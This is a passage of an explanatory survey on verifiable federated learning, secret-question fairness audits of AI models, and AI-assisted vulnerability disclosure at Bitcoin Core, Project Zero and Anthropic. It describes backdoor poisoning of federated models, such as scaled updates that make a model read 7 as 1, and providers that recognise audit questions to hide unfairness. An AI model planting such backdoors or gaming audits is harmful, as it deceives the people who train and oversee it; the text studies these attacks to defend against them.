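where g and h are fixed public values. If Ana commits to 2 and Ben to 3, multiplying their commitments gives g⁵ with the two random numbers added in the exponent of h. That is a valid commitment to 5, and it reveals neither 2 nor 3.

The participant then proves that each committed number lies in the permitted range. To show that a number is between 0 and 15, for example, the participant can prove that it equals 8a + 4b + 2c + d, where a, b, c and d are each 0 or 1, without revealing these digits. Carla can't write 400 in this form, so she can't produce the proof.

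A client might try to prove that 4 is in range and then send 400. The server prevents this by combining all the clients' commitments and checking that the result matches the total from secure aggregation.

*EIFFeL* (2021) can enforce other checks and removes updates that fail them. With 100 participants, 10 of them dishonest, it trained a model to recognize handwritten digits as accurately as one trained without the attack, and each round took 2.4 seconds. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2022) made secure aggregation more efficient and added proofs that updates stay within several kinds of bounds. According to the published version, a participant needs less than 80 seconds of computation for an update of 250,000 numbers.

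That is a small model by current standards. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) explains that the computation for RoFL's proofs grows in proportion to the number of weights, although the proof size grows only logarithmically. If ACORN's computation also grows proportionally, an update of a billion numbers could take each participant up to 3.7 days per round.

*Armadillo* notes that in one version of ACORN, the server can detect cheating but has no guarantee of getting a total, so one dishonest participant might stop a round even if caught. Newer designs, including *Armadillo*, are meant to produce a total from the valid updates anyway.

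### What a bound stops and what it lets through

With n participants and a bound of B on the size of each update, no single participant can move the average by more than B/n. This prevents the crudest attacks, which depend on scaling up an update. In one of Lycklama and colleagues' experiments, the server chose 30 participants per round, and one of them tried to make the model read the digit 7 as a 1. Averaging divides each update by 30, so the attacker multiplied its update by 30 and planted the backdoor in a single round. In another experiment, with 40 participants per round, one attacker multiplied its update by 100 and made the model label green cars as birds.

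A bound stopped both attacks, even though the attackers knew the bound and tried three ways of adapting to it. When an attacker took part in every round and there was no bound, the backdoor worked more than 95 percent of the time on the digits and more than 80 percent of the time on the cars. A suitable bound prevented this with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

The operator has to publish the bound because honest participants need to know how far to clip their own updates. An attacker therefore knows the bound too and can submit an update right at the limit. A known tolerance in a training proof may let a forger pass off a fake record, but here the attacker can shift the average only as far as the bound allows.

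Bounds on the size of updates protect much less against backdoors for rare inputs. Lycklama and colleagues tried to make one model misread only sevens with a crossbar, a style common in Europe, and to make another model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Honest participants had few or no such images, so their updates did little to correct the mistake, and the attacker didn't need to enlarge its own updates.

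A bound also limits only an update's length, not its direction. The updates (3, 4) and (−3, −4) point in opposite directions, but both have a norm of 5. An attacker who controls enough participants can send reversed updates that all satisfy the bound.

A participant could instead prove that it carried out a training step correctly. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) lists this as a possible proof but says practical systems usually prove simpler statements, because participants have to do the computing. Such a proof would rule out invented updates, but a participant could still train correctly on pictures it had deliberately mislabelled.

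### Checking the server, and who can read a blockchain

Participants may also doubt that the server followed its own rule. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, propose a way for outsiders to check. Participants publish commitments to their updates on a board where nobody can delete anything, such as a blockchain, and send the updates themselves to the server. The server compares each update u with the average v using their cosine similarity:

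cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The server discards updates whose similarity is below a public threshold, averages the rest and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it did so correctly. The proof has to cover every valid commitment made before the deadline, so the server can't secretly leave out a participant.

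The proof doesn't reveal which updates the server rejected, or how many. An attacker knows the threshold but isn't told directly whether its last update passed, so it's harder to work out how much it can manipulate an update without being rejected. It still receives the new model and may learn something from that.

This check catches the reversed update that a bound would miss. But the updates (3, 4) and (300, 400) have the same cosine similarity with any average, so a system that checks direction also needs a limit on length. Lesaignoux and colleagues report that accuracy fell by less than 4 percent on average under the attacks they tried, and that proofs took minutes to make and check.

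In the system designed by Lesaignoux and colleagues, the server sees every update, so participants have to trust it with their privacy, though not to calculate correctly. RoFL and ACORN make roughly the opposite choice by hiding the updates from the server. Lesaignoux and colleagues considered hiding updates, resisting poisoning and proving the server's work together too much for one paper.

A blockchain helps with such checks because nobody can quietly rewrite it, but that permanence also makes it a bad place to store the updates. Anyone with access to the chain could try to reconstruct the training data from them, and try again whenever a better attack appeared. Publishing only commitments avoids this. The commitments in the formula above hide their contents even from someone with unlimited computing power, since every possible u matches the published value for some r.

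Lesaignoux and colleagues use one commitment per weight. At a typical 32 bytes each, the commitments for a model with a billion weights would take up 32 gigabytes per participant per round, eight times as much as the update itself in 32-bit numbers. Ordinary signatures would also show who took part in each round. Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest group signatures, which prove that some member of the group signed without showing which one, but can still expose anyone who submits twice in a round.

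*Unlocking potential of open source model training in decentralized federated learning environment* (Pavlova, Melnikov and colleagues, 2025) combines a blockchain with publicly verifiable secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces. Outsiders can check the pieces without learning the secret, but participants who pool enough of them can recover it. The paper reports a relatively small overhead.

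Other designs restrict who can read the chain. *LiFeChain* (2025) stores short codes derived from the updates, and these codes could reveal the direction of a participant's gradients. Only approved members can read the chain, and even they can't interpret the codes without a secret value held by a committee of servers. Outsiders therefore can't check anything, and members have to trust the committee. The committee could replace the secret after a leak, but anyone with the old secret and a copy of the chain could still interpret every code recorded under that secret.

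## Secret test questions: fairness audits by many auditors

A fairness audit asks a model many questions and compares how it treats different groups of people. Auditors keep the questions secret because a company that knew them could make its model answer them fairly without changing how it treats its customers. In federated learning, by contrast, participants hide their updates to protect their data.

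*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up. This made the library look cleaner to the regulators and saved Meta the cost of checking every advertiser.

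### Demographic parity

Demographic parity compares how often a model gives two groups a particular answer, such as approval for a loan:

gap = P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B)

Suppose a lender's model approves 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, a gap of 20 percentage points. The lender recognizes 60 percent of the audit questions and approves 40 percent of each group on those. The audit then finds these approval rates:

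- men: 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 50 = 44 percent
- women: 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 30 = 36 percent

The audit measures a gap of 8 points, because only the other 40 percent of the questions show the true gap of 20. An auditor who tolerates 10 points would pass the lender.

Demographic parity does not account for why the groups differ. If the men in this example earn more, part of the gap may come from income. A related measure, equality of opportunity, compares only people who should have been approved, but the auditor then has to know the right decision for each person.

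A provider may need to change very few answers to hide unfairness. With 400 questions, half about each group, each changed answer moves the gap between the groups by half a percentage point, so Godinot and colleagues point out that two changes are enough to hide one point of unfairness. To detect such changes, the auditor can include questions whose usual answers it already knows, for instance from asking them through an ordinary account. As with random checks of training steps, small cheats are hard to catch this way. If the provider changes two of the 400 answers and can't recognize the known questions, an auditor who includes 20 of them has only about a 10 percent chance of catching it.

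Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the real questions in a much larger set. The provider answers the whole set and commits to its answers. The auditor then fetches the answers it wants by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading database entries without revealing to the database's owner which entries were read.

The provider no longer knows which 400 answers count. If the model says yes about half the time, the measured gap varies by about 5 points (one standard deviation) between random sets of 400. With a tolerance of 10 points and a true gap of 11, a rough calculation suggests that a provider would have to change 4.6 percent of its answers to have a 95 percent chance of passing, instead of 0.5 percent. An auditor using twenty known questions would then catch the provider 61 percent of the time. However, the auditor has to collect many more realistic questions,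 and the provider has to answer them all.

### Auditors who share only totals

One auditor rarely has enough realistic questions. Hospitals and employers have suitable records, but they can't share them freely, and each has records on only some kinds of people. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) presents AUDITOPUS, a method that lets such organizations audit a model together while keeping their questions private.

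The auditors share counts because averaging their separate results can be misleading. Suppose two auditors, Ana and Ben, test a model that screens job applicants. Ana tests it on 90 men and 10 women, and it accepts half of each group. Ben tests it on 10 men and 90 women, and it accepts a tenth of each group. Each finds no gap between the acceptance rates for men and women. But across both tests, the model accepted 46 of 100 men and 14 of 100 women, a gap of 32 percentage points.

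AUDITOPUS works in rounds:

1. Each auditor draws 300 questions at random from its own set and puts them to the model. It never reuses a question.
2. It updates four running totals, which count the questions about each group and the positive answers for each.
3. It signs its totals and sends them to its neighbours, which are a few other auditors, together with the latest signed totals it has received from everyone else.
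4. It weights all the totals it holds and calculates the gap.

The auditors pass totals one neighbour further each round, so they don't need a central server. The rule against reusing questions also improves accuracy. When honest auditors drew repeatedly from the same questions, small sets counted as much as large ones, and in one case the measured gap was 15.7 points instead of 22.8.

A dishonest auditor, perhaps one paid by the provider, can send invented totals. Nobody else sees its questions, so nobody can check the totals directly. In a test where auditors exchanged totals only once, two dishonest auditors among 22 made a 23-point gap look smaller than 5 points. The robust combining rules used in federated learning don't help much, because they discard unusual reports, including those from an honest hospital with unusual patients.

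AUDITOPUS therefore compares each auditor with its own past. An honest auditor keeps drawing from the same set of questions, so its results should stay about the same. If an auditor's earlier positive rate for a group was p, and it now reports s positive answers to m questions, the deviation is

z = (s − mp) / √(mp(1 − p))

Suppose Ana's earlier rate was 40 percent and she now asks 150 questions about that group. She should get about 60 positive answers, with a standard deviation of 6. If she reports 66, z is 1, and if she reports 90, z is 5.

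The other auditors run the same check on her rate for the second group and on how she splits her questions between the groups. They take S, the largest of the three deviations in absolute value, capped at 8, and multiply her new counts by 1/(1 + S)². A deviation of 1 leaves a quarter of the weight, and a deviation of 5 leaves one thirty-sixth. In a typical honest report, chance alone makes the largest deviation about 1.3, so even honest auditors usually keep about a fifth of their weight. Their reports still count for far more than reports that change sharply.

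### Results with up to 19 dishonest auditors

Biswas and colleagues simulated audits of two language models. Llama guessed people's occupations from short biographies, and Qwen judged whether online comments were toxic. Twenty honest auditors worked alongside 1 to 19 dishonest ones, with 380 runs per case. The verdict was based on the median of the auditors' estimates. Every model had a gap above the tolerance of 5 points, so every "fair" verdict was wrong. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a "fair" verdict.

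| Case | True gap (points) | No defence | Median | Trimmed mean | AUDITOPUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled a nurse: men and women | 27.2 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Labelled a physician: women and men | 14.8 | 97 | 46 | 71 | 0 |
| Labelled a teacher: men and women | 6.3 | 100 | 20 | 53 | 9 |
| Labelled toxic: comments about Christians and Muslims | 22.8 | 95 | 42 | 63 | 0 |
| Labelled toxic: comments about Christians and Jews | 19.0 | 99 | 33 | 35 | 0 |
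| Labelled toxic: comments about Black and white people | 6.0 | 97 | 68 | 80 | 78 |

AUDITOPUS never passed a model with a large or medium gap, even when 19 of the 39 auditors were dishonest. For both models, it cut the average error from about 16 points to 3.4.

The method failed in the last case, where the gap was only one point above the tolerance. Even without dishonest auditors, it passed the model in half the runs, because it gave less weight to honest reports that looked odd by chance, which shifted the estimate by about a point. With 19 dishonest auditors, it passed the model every time. The method also needs enough rounds to build up a history. When auditors asked 3,000 questions per round, which left about six rounds, six dishonest auditors got the model passed in the teacher case in 40 percent of runs.

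A large gap in these tests doesn't necessarily mean the model was unjust. Llama labelled 30.0 percent of the women in healthcare as nurses and 2.8 percent of the men, but more women than men work as nurses, so many of those labels were probably correct. The experiments test whether auditors can measure the gap, whatever its cause.

The tests also leave out some likely opponents. The dishonest auditors always tried to make the model look fair, so the results don't show what auditors working for a competitor could do, or how often AUDITOPUS would fail a fair model. The simulated attackers responded to the honest totals but didn't design their reports around the consistency check. Biswas and colleagues argue that attackers would lose much of their influence by evading such a check, but didn't measure the loss.

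### Do audit questions look like ordinary traffic?

AUDITOPUS assumes the provider can't tell audit questions from those of regular users. The experiments don't test this assumption, because Biswas and colleagues collected each model's answers once and reused them in every simulated audit.

The assumption is plausible for a hospital that already sends similar patient notes to the model every day. It is much weaker for a regulator because, according to Godinot and colleagues, providers usually know about regulatory audits or can easily detect them. The number of questions may also stand out, since the nurse case required about 4,700 per honest auditor.

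To keep out fake participants, AUDITOPUS admits only approved auditors, who know one another's identities. It assumes that dishonest auditors work with the provider, so they could tell the provider who the honest auditors are. If the provider then recognized 60 percent of the honest auditors' questions, as in the lender example, those auditors would add up their answers correctly and still report 8 points instead of 20. The consistency check wouldn't reveal this, because it is meant to catch false reports, and the honest auditors would be accurately reporting the answers they received.

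Auditors can make the assumption safer by sending questions through ordinary customers' accounts, mixed with those customers' normal work. They can also send some questions through unrelated accounts and compare the answers. Both measures cost money and depend on finding customers willing to help.

### Checking a verdict from secret questions

Keeping the questions secret makes the verdict harder for others to trust. A provider that fails can claim that the questions were unrepresentative, and the public can't tell whether the auditor asked any questions at all. Outsiders with the signed totals from AUDITOPUS could check the addition, but not whether the totals came from real answers. Bittensor's public scores have the same weakness, since they don't show whether a validator tested anyone.

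An auditor can publish a commitment to the questions before the audit, so that it can't secretly replace them after seeing the answers. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for public rankings of models, and would also require developers to commit to a fixed version of the model before testing. Making a commitment takes almost no computation, but it prevents the auditor from correcting a badly worded question later. The commitment also doesn't show that the questions were representative or that the auditor reported the answers truthfully. The provider could sign each answer to prevent false reports, but if it signs only audited answers, it knows which answers are being audited.

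Releasing the questions after the audit lets outsiders judge them and rerun the test, but the auditor must then retire them because developers can train on them. Hospitals usually can't release patient records, and the provider may have changed its model before anyone repeats the test. The auditor can limit the loss by committing to the full set of questions and then releasing a random sample. If 50 of 1,000 questions are faulty, a sample of 100 has a better than 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, and the other 900 questions stay secret.

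Replacing questions limits the damage from a leak, but the auditor has to keep finding new ones, and results become harder to compare over time. With 400 new questions in each audit, the difference between two years' results has a standard deviation of about 7 points even if the model hasn't changed, so a fall from 12 points to 8 would be weak evidence that it had. Reducing that standard deviation to 1.4 points would take 10,000 questions per audit. Keeping some old questions makes comparison easier but gives the provider longer to learn them.

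With several independent auditors, no single one decides the verdict. Suppose each of 20 auditors has a 5 percent chance of leaking its questions. If they all hold the same set, the chance that at least one leaks it is 64 percent. If each has its own set, leaks expose an average of 5 percent of the questions. However, auditors with separate questions can't check one another's answers directly, and the project needs 20 organizations that can each collect good questions. Sharing a few questions would allow some direct checks but increase the exposure from leaks.

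### TRUST and the audit of reasoning records

TRUST has many auditors check reasoning records, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Huang and colleagues give the example of two models that calculate a patient's stroke risk. Both get the right score of 2, so an auditor who saw only the score would pass them both. But one model confuses the patient's age with his weight, skips a rule and infers high blood pressure from a kidney test.

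Providers have reason to keep such records private, since competitors could use them to train copies of the model. TRUST therefore divides each record into small encrypted segments and gives each auditor only the assigned segment and the steps immediately before it. It also mixes records from several providers so that auditors don't know whose work they are reading. Programs check calculations, language models check ordinary reasoning, and human experts check the hardest parts. *TRUST* acknowledges that this protection may cause auditors to miss an error that appears only when several segments are read together.

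Auditors put up stake and vote by commit-reveal. They earn a reward for agreeing with the panel's verdict and may lose stake for disagreeing. The system also gives them hidden test items with known answers, which work only as long as auditors can't recognize them. A public blockchain records the votes and verdicts, but not the readable text.

Huang and colleagues support the design with a theorem. Under its conditions, a sound record rarely fails, honest auditors make money and dishonest ones lose it. The theorem gives no upper limit on the chance that a flawed record passes, which most users of an audit would want to know. It assumes that auditors make mistakes independently and that the language models are never dishonest. It also counts auditors as correct when they agree with the panel, so an honest expert who notices an error that the others miss may lose stake.

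The mathematics needs repair too. The safety proof uses the variance of the vote total where its inequality requires a number at least four times as large, so the published condition is too weak. There is also a mistake in an example with five human experts, at least four of whom must approve a segment. A tenth of experts are dishonest and always vote wrongly, and the honest ones are right 70 percent of the time. Each vote is therefore correct with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the panel approves a sound segment with probability

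5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ = 0.39

Huang and colleagues give 84.7 percent instead of 39 percent. Adding many more experts wouldn't solve the problem, because on average 63 percent would vote correctly and approval requires 66 percent. A very large panel would therefore reject nearly every sound segment.

*TRUST* reports an accuracy of 72.4 percent, 4 to 18 percent above other methods, and good results with 30 human participants. It names the models and benchmarks but doesn't describe the experiments in enough detail to judge these figures. An earlier paper, *TRUST* (2025), proposed the divided records and the mix of auditors.

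Much of the rest is a plan for an open network in which anyone can audit or verify the outcome, and financial incentives are meant to keep auditors honest. At present, outsiders could recount the votes but couldn't read the segments to check whether the votes were right. Huang and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs might one day show that a record is sound without revealing any of it. Such a proof would need a precise rule for what counts as sound, which is available for arithmetic but not for most medical or legal judgement.

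## Public source code when AI can find the flaws

A network can't replace the software its participants run as easily as an auditor can replace leaked test questions. Strangers who join the network also have good reason to want the source code before they install a program on their own machines. Once the code is public, anyone can check what the program does or search it for flaws.

That search used to take a skilled person weeks or months. In the year to November 2026, the Claude language models identified 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, according to Anthropic (2026), which develops them. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings, so the unreviewed ones may be less reliable.

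### Anderson's argument that openness makes no difference

In 2002 Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that opening the code helps attackers and defenders equally in an ideal case. He started from a standard model of how people find bugs, in which a large program has many flaws, some easy to find and some very hard. Testers remove the easy ones first, so each further flaw takes longer to find.

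Suppose a flaw turns up on average r times per hour of testing. The chance that it survives t hours is e^(−rt), so testers find new flaws at a rate equal to the sum of r·e^(−rt) over all the flaws. If r varies widely from flaw to flaw, this sum is roughly

K / t

where K depends on how many flaws the program started with. With K = 5, an attacker who arrives after 10,000 hours of testing needs about 2,000 hours to find a flaw.

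Now suppose the developers had kept the code closed, and that this made searching λ times slower for everyone. The testers' t hours would have achieved only as much as t/λ hours with the code. They would have left more flaws behind, and someone with the code would find the next one at a rate of λK/t. But the attacker doesn't have the code either and works λ times more slowly, so the attacker's rate is

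(1/λ) × (λK/t) = K/t

With λ = 10, the testers' 10,000 hours count as 1,000, so someone searching with the code would then find one flaw every 200 hours. The attacker searches without the code and again needs 2,000 hours per flaw.

The same algebra applies to an AI tool that makes everyone's searches 100 times faster. Its effect also cancels out, provided defenders have used it as thoroughly as they used the old methods. At first they haven't, so a lot depends on who searches first. An attacker who gets the tool after 10,000 hours of ordinary testing needs 20 hours to find a flaw instead of 2,000. If the defenders first spend 100 hours with the tool, the attacker needs 40 hours. It takes another 10,000 hours of testing with the tool to bring the figure back to about 2,000.

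### Cal.com closes its code

Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its source code in April 2026 over the danger that attackers would use AI to search it for flaws. A security vendor claims that open applications are five to ten times easier to exploit, but it has a commercial interest in alarming figures, and a fair comparison would need open and closed programs of similar size, age and testing. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't support closing the code under Anderson's model, because it is only a value for λ, which cancels out.

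It cancels because closing the code slows both sides equally. A company that closes its code still lets its own staff read it. If they do a share s of the testing, an attacker needs

1 − s + λs

times as long as before. With λ = 10 and staff doing a fifth of the testing, that is 2.8 times as long. Outsiders may also stop looking for flaws to report once they can't read the code. If they all stop, the factor falls to λs, which is 2 when staff do a fifth of the testing and 0.5 when they do a twentieth. In the last case, closing the code halves the attacker's work.

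AI probably helps Cal.com here, since a company can now search its own code for flaws without waiting for volunteers. But anyone who copied the code before April 2026 still has it, and much of the current program probably resembles that copy. Park and Park's model of hackers also suggests that a closed system attracts a larger share of people who would exploit a flaw rather than report it.

A company that runs its program on its own servers can keep the whole program away from attackers, but a decentralized network has to give every participant a copy. If the network closed its source code, attackers would still have the compiled program, which takes longer to study, though language models may learn to read that too. Honest participants would no longer know what they were running.

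### Embargoes and rediscovery

Developers can publish their code and still keep a particular flaw secret for a while. The blog post *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Rants of a deranged squirrel, 2026) explains the usual reason for an embargo. If two companies' products share a flaw and one company releases its fix first, attackers can study the fix and use what they learn against the other, so the companies agree on a date before which nobody publishes anything.

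An embargo works only while attackers don't find the flaw. If they have a 1 percent chance of finding it each month, an 18-month embargo fails about 17 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent if the monthly chance is 20 percent. Nobody knows the rate for a given program, but there are signs that AI has raised it. The best-documented signs in a decentralized network come from Bitcoin.

Bitcoin is a payment network, not an AI system. It consists of independently run computers, called nodes, whose operators decide for themselves when to upgrade. Its reference software, Bitcoin Core, is open source, and the project publishes its rules for disclosing flaws along with past advisories.

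The project used to disclose little. In a 2024 post to the developers' mailing list, Poinsot and five colleagues admitted that it had done a poor job of publishing serious bugs, and that many users had come to believe the software never had any. They introduced fixed rules based on severity. In the version in force until October 2026, Bitcoin Core's *Security Advisories* set these periods:

- The project disclosed low-severity flaws two weeks after the release of a major version with the fix.
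- It disclosed medium and high-severity flaws two weeks after support ended for the last affected version, about a year after the fix first came out.
- It handled critical flaws, such as one that lets someone create coins, case by case.

### A fix with a misleading title

A high-severity flaw, listed in a public catalogue as CVE-2024-52911, shows how such an embargo worked. A specially made block of transactions could crash a node by making it use memory it had already released. According to Bitcoin Optech (2026), an attacker would have needed enough computing power to produce the block, and the flaw affected versions released after 0.14.0, which came out in March 2017.

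Cory Fields of MIT's Digital Currency Initiative privately reported a high-severity memory bug in Bitcoin Core on 2 November 2024. Four days later, the developer Pieter Wuille proposed a fix titled "Improve parallel script validation error debug logging", according to The Block's *Bitcoin Core quietly patched high-severity memory bug months before public disclosure*. The title was meant to keep attackers from noticing the flaw. The project added the fix to the public code in December and released it in version 29.0 in April 2025. Support for the last affected versions, 28.x, ended on 19 April 2026, and Goegge (2026) announced the flaw on 5 May in *Public disclosure of one high severity Bitcoin Core advisory (CVE-2024-52911)*.

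The embargo had lasted 18 months. In a reply to Goegge, Antoine Riard noted that nobody had found the flaw in the seven years before Fields reported it, which suggests that a flaw like this could once stay secret for a long time. He also thought an attacker might be able to use it to do more than crash a node, though not easily.

Anyone could have read the fix during those 18 months. *Responsible disclosure of bugs* (Maxwell, 2017) quotes the developer Anthony Towns, who found it hard to imagine that nobody was following Bitcoin's public record of code changes for ideas about attacks. A dull title may hide a fix from a busy human reader, but it offers much less protection against a program that reads every change and checks whether it repairs a flaw.

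The embargo was supposed to give operators time to upgrade, but many didn't. TodayOnChain's *Bitcoin Core quietly patched high-severity memory bug months before public disclosure* estimates that about 43 percent of nodes were still running vulnerable versions when the project announced the flaw. Their operators had gone more than a year without being told about it. Those on 28.x, which the project still supported for most of that time, could get the fix only by upgrading to a new major version.

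### The rule of October 2026

Poinsot proposed a faster procedure on 16 October 2026, and the project adopted it six days later. Under this procedure, described in iProUP's *Bitcoin cambia sus reglas de seguridad a causa de la IA* (2026), maintainers can classify a newly reported flaw as "easily discoverable" if someone could find it with minimal effort, for instance by asking a language model a simple question. The classification doesn't depend on whether AI actually found the flaw. The project then fixes every major version it supports, releases the updates as soon as possible and publishes the details at the same time.

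Poinsot argued that keeping such flaws secret no longer gives meaningful protection, because others can find them so easily. The embargo also delays the corrected version. Attackers would infer that something was wrong from a sudden update to several old versions, so a project that wants to keep a flaw secret has to include the fix in its normal releases.

The first flaws published after the change were three that AI had helped to find. One let attackers crash nodes on Windows, macOS and BSD by filling their memory. BTC-ECHO reports that developers confirmed this flaw on 23 October and released updates on 27 October. Another could make some Windows and 32-bit nodes fail, and restarting them didn't help. Publication revealed a flaw that upgrading can't yet fix on certain 32-bit systems or on nodes that store data on older FAT32 disks.

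A fourth flaw, CVE-2026-117348, shows why the project changed the rule and how much delay remains. Nodes announce new transactions to each other in messages that can list up to 50,000 of them. An attacker could send a transaction whose predecessors were missing, then list it 50,000 times in one message. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *Bitcoin Core Node-Stall Bug Leaves 29.x Users Without a Fix* that the node repeated the same expensive check for each copy and stopped responding to other nodes for more than a dozen seconds. With the fix, the node checks each transaction once per message.

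Project Loupe, a scanner that runs language models over Bitcoin software, reported the flaw in July. A second developer found it independently in August, according to BTC-ECHO's *Leicht auffindbar*. One case can't show how often flaws are rediscovered, but a flaw that a second person finds within about two months is a poor candidate for a year-long embargo.

| | CVE-2024-52911 | CVE-2026-117348 |
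|---|---|---|
| Severity | High | Medium |
| Private report | 2 November 2024 | 8 July 2026 |
| Fix in the public code | December 2024 | 6 August 2026 |
| First release with the fix | April 2025 | 27 October 2026 |
| Public announcement | 5 May 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
| Report to announcement | 18 months | 4½ months |

Under the old rule, the project would probably have kept the second flaw secret until late 2027. Still, the fix was in the public code for 106 days before the announcement, and anyone reading the changes could have worked out the attack. Most of that time passed before the new rule existed, but even after the first release with the fix came out on 27 October, versions 30.5 and 31.3 took another 24 days. Chowdhary mentions no known attacks.

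The project still keeps long embargoes for flaws it considers hard to find. In November 2026 it disclosed three more. *Bitcoin Core Warns of Tor Bug Affecting Thousands of Nodes* (Thompson, 2026) describes them as affecting privacy settings, miners' lists of waiting transactions and the processing of blocks. These were probably the three flaws that the developers had announced in October as already fixed in version 30.0, which was 13 months old by the time of the November disclosure.

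A rough calculation suggests why the project might treat the two kinds of flaw differently. If 43 percent of nodes were still vulnerable about 13 months after version 29.0 came out, and operators upgraded at a steady rate, the vulnerable share halved about every ten months. Attackers could learn of a flaw by finding it themselves or from the announcement. If the chance of rediscovery is 1 percent each month, an average of 46 percent of nodes are still vulnerable when attackers learn of the flaw, compared with 78 percent if the chance is 20 percent.

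Announcing the flaw on release day would leave nearly every node vulnerable at first, so in this calculation the embargo always helps somewhat. But its advantage shrinks from 54 percentage points to 22, and the calculation omits two of its drawbacks. Operators who haven't heard of a flaw have less reason to update quickly, and those on older versions may have no fix to install. For a flaw that is easy to find, these drawbacks could plausibly outweigh the remaining benefit.

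The difficulty is deciding which flaws are easy to find. Next year's models may easily find a flaw that today's models miss, before its embargo ends. Maintainers could run each new model over the vulnerable code and end the embargo if the model finds the flaw.

### Shorter deadlines at Project Zero and Anthropic

Companies that search other people's software for flaws have reached similar conclusions. Researchers who report a flaw usually set a deadline after which they will publish it, so that the developer can't ignore the report forever. In November 2026, Anthropic and Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used products, both announced shorter deadlines.

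Project Zero's previous rule, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, gave developers 90 days to fix a flaw. If they met the deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the fix, so that users had time to install it. Under the replacement, described in Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, the team publishes on a fixed day whether or not there is a fix. The limit is 90 days at first, 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. The table applies each rule to the two examples in the old policy.

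| Fix available on | Old rule publishes on | 90-day rule | 60-day rule | 30-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, 17 days before the fix |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, 23 days before the fix | Day 30, 53 days before the fix |

Project Zero gives three reasons, all connected with language models. Attackers are more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo. They can also turn a published fix into an attack much faster, and the team now assumes they do it instantly, which it calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". If so, waiting a month after the fix gives users a false sense of secrecy. The team also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to argue with developers about whether each one counts as fixed.

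Developers objected that a sudden change would give attackers unfixed flaws while development teams were still learning to work faster. They also warned that a strict deadline could make them fix Project Zero's findings before more serious flaws reported by others, and that developers with no hope of meeting it might stop trying. The staged schedule responds to the first objection but does little about the second, because Project Zero refuses to let severity affect the date.

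Anthropic's disclosure deadlines depend on severity. For reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. The previous limit was 90 days regardless of severity. A developer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and flaws that attackers are already using have a seven-day limit. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* reports that Anthropic is seeing different parties find the same flaw more often, and no longer expects a reported flaw to stay private for months.

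The two organizations disagree about how long to withhold details once a fix exists. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, while Project Zero has abolished the wait. If a serious flaw were fixed on day 20, Anthropic would publish the full details around day 50. From 2028, Project Zero would publish them on day 30. Project Zero's view seems right for attackers who can reconstruct a flaw from its fix. Anthropic's delay may still stop less capable attackers, who could otherwise use the published explanation instead of working out the flaw themselves. This protection matters more where people upgrade slowly.

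Researchers can also disclose that a flaw exists without giving its details. In 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing, within about a week of a report, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. Willis (2025) presented this as an extra step before the usual 90 days. Such a notice helps people who build on the product prepare for a fix. Attackers can also learn from it where to search, which is more useful to them when searching takes little effort.

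### The work left to maintainers

Finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and to its knowledge the maintainers had fixed 629, or 12 percent. Some reports were recent, and 3,225 of the 5,087 went to maintainers without being checked by an outside firm, so they may include false alarms. Even so, thousands of the reported flaws were probably still unfixed, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

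A short disclosure deadline does the most harm when many reports arrive together. Suppose a maintainer receives ten reports of serious flaws on the same day and can fix one a week. With a 90-day deadline, all ten are fixed in time, the last on day 70. With a 30-day deadline, four are fixed in time and six become public without a fix. A 14-day extension would allow two more to be fixed in time.

Anthropic tries to avoid this by agreeing on a pace with the project before it sends a large batch, and including a proposed fix where it can. That helps the maintainer, but attackers can find a flaw just as easily while it waits in Anthropic's queue as in the maintainer's. Anthropic also sells the kind of tool that causes the problem, so its assurances about the burden deserve some caution.

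Anthropic has also had trouble meeting its own deadlines for disclosing flaws. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells vulnerability information, found ten undisclosed flaws that had passed the 90-day limit and 168 more about to reach it. Garrity complained that Anthropic was sending mixed messages with its various extensions and exceptions. When Anthropic announced the new deadlines, it was still holding serious reports that were overdue under the old ones, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

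Outsiders can follow this because Anthropic publishes a commitment to each finding, which is a hash of the finding's details. Its ledger had 7,349 entries in early November. An entry shows only the hash and a date until the report goes out. Anthropic then adds the severity, and when the disclosure period ends, it adds the project's name and the type of flaw. Withdrawn entries stay in the ledger, marked as withdrawn.

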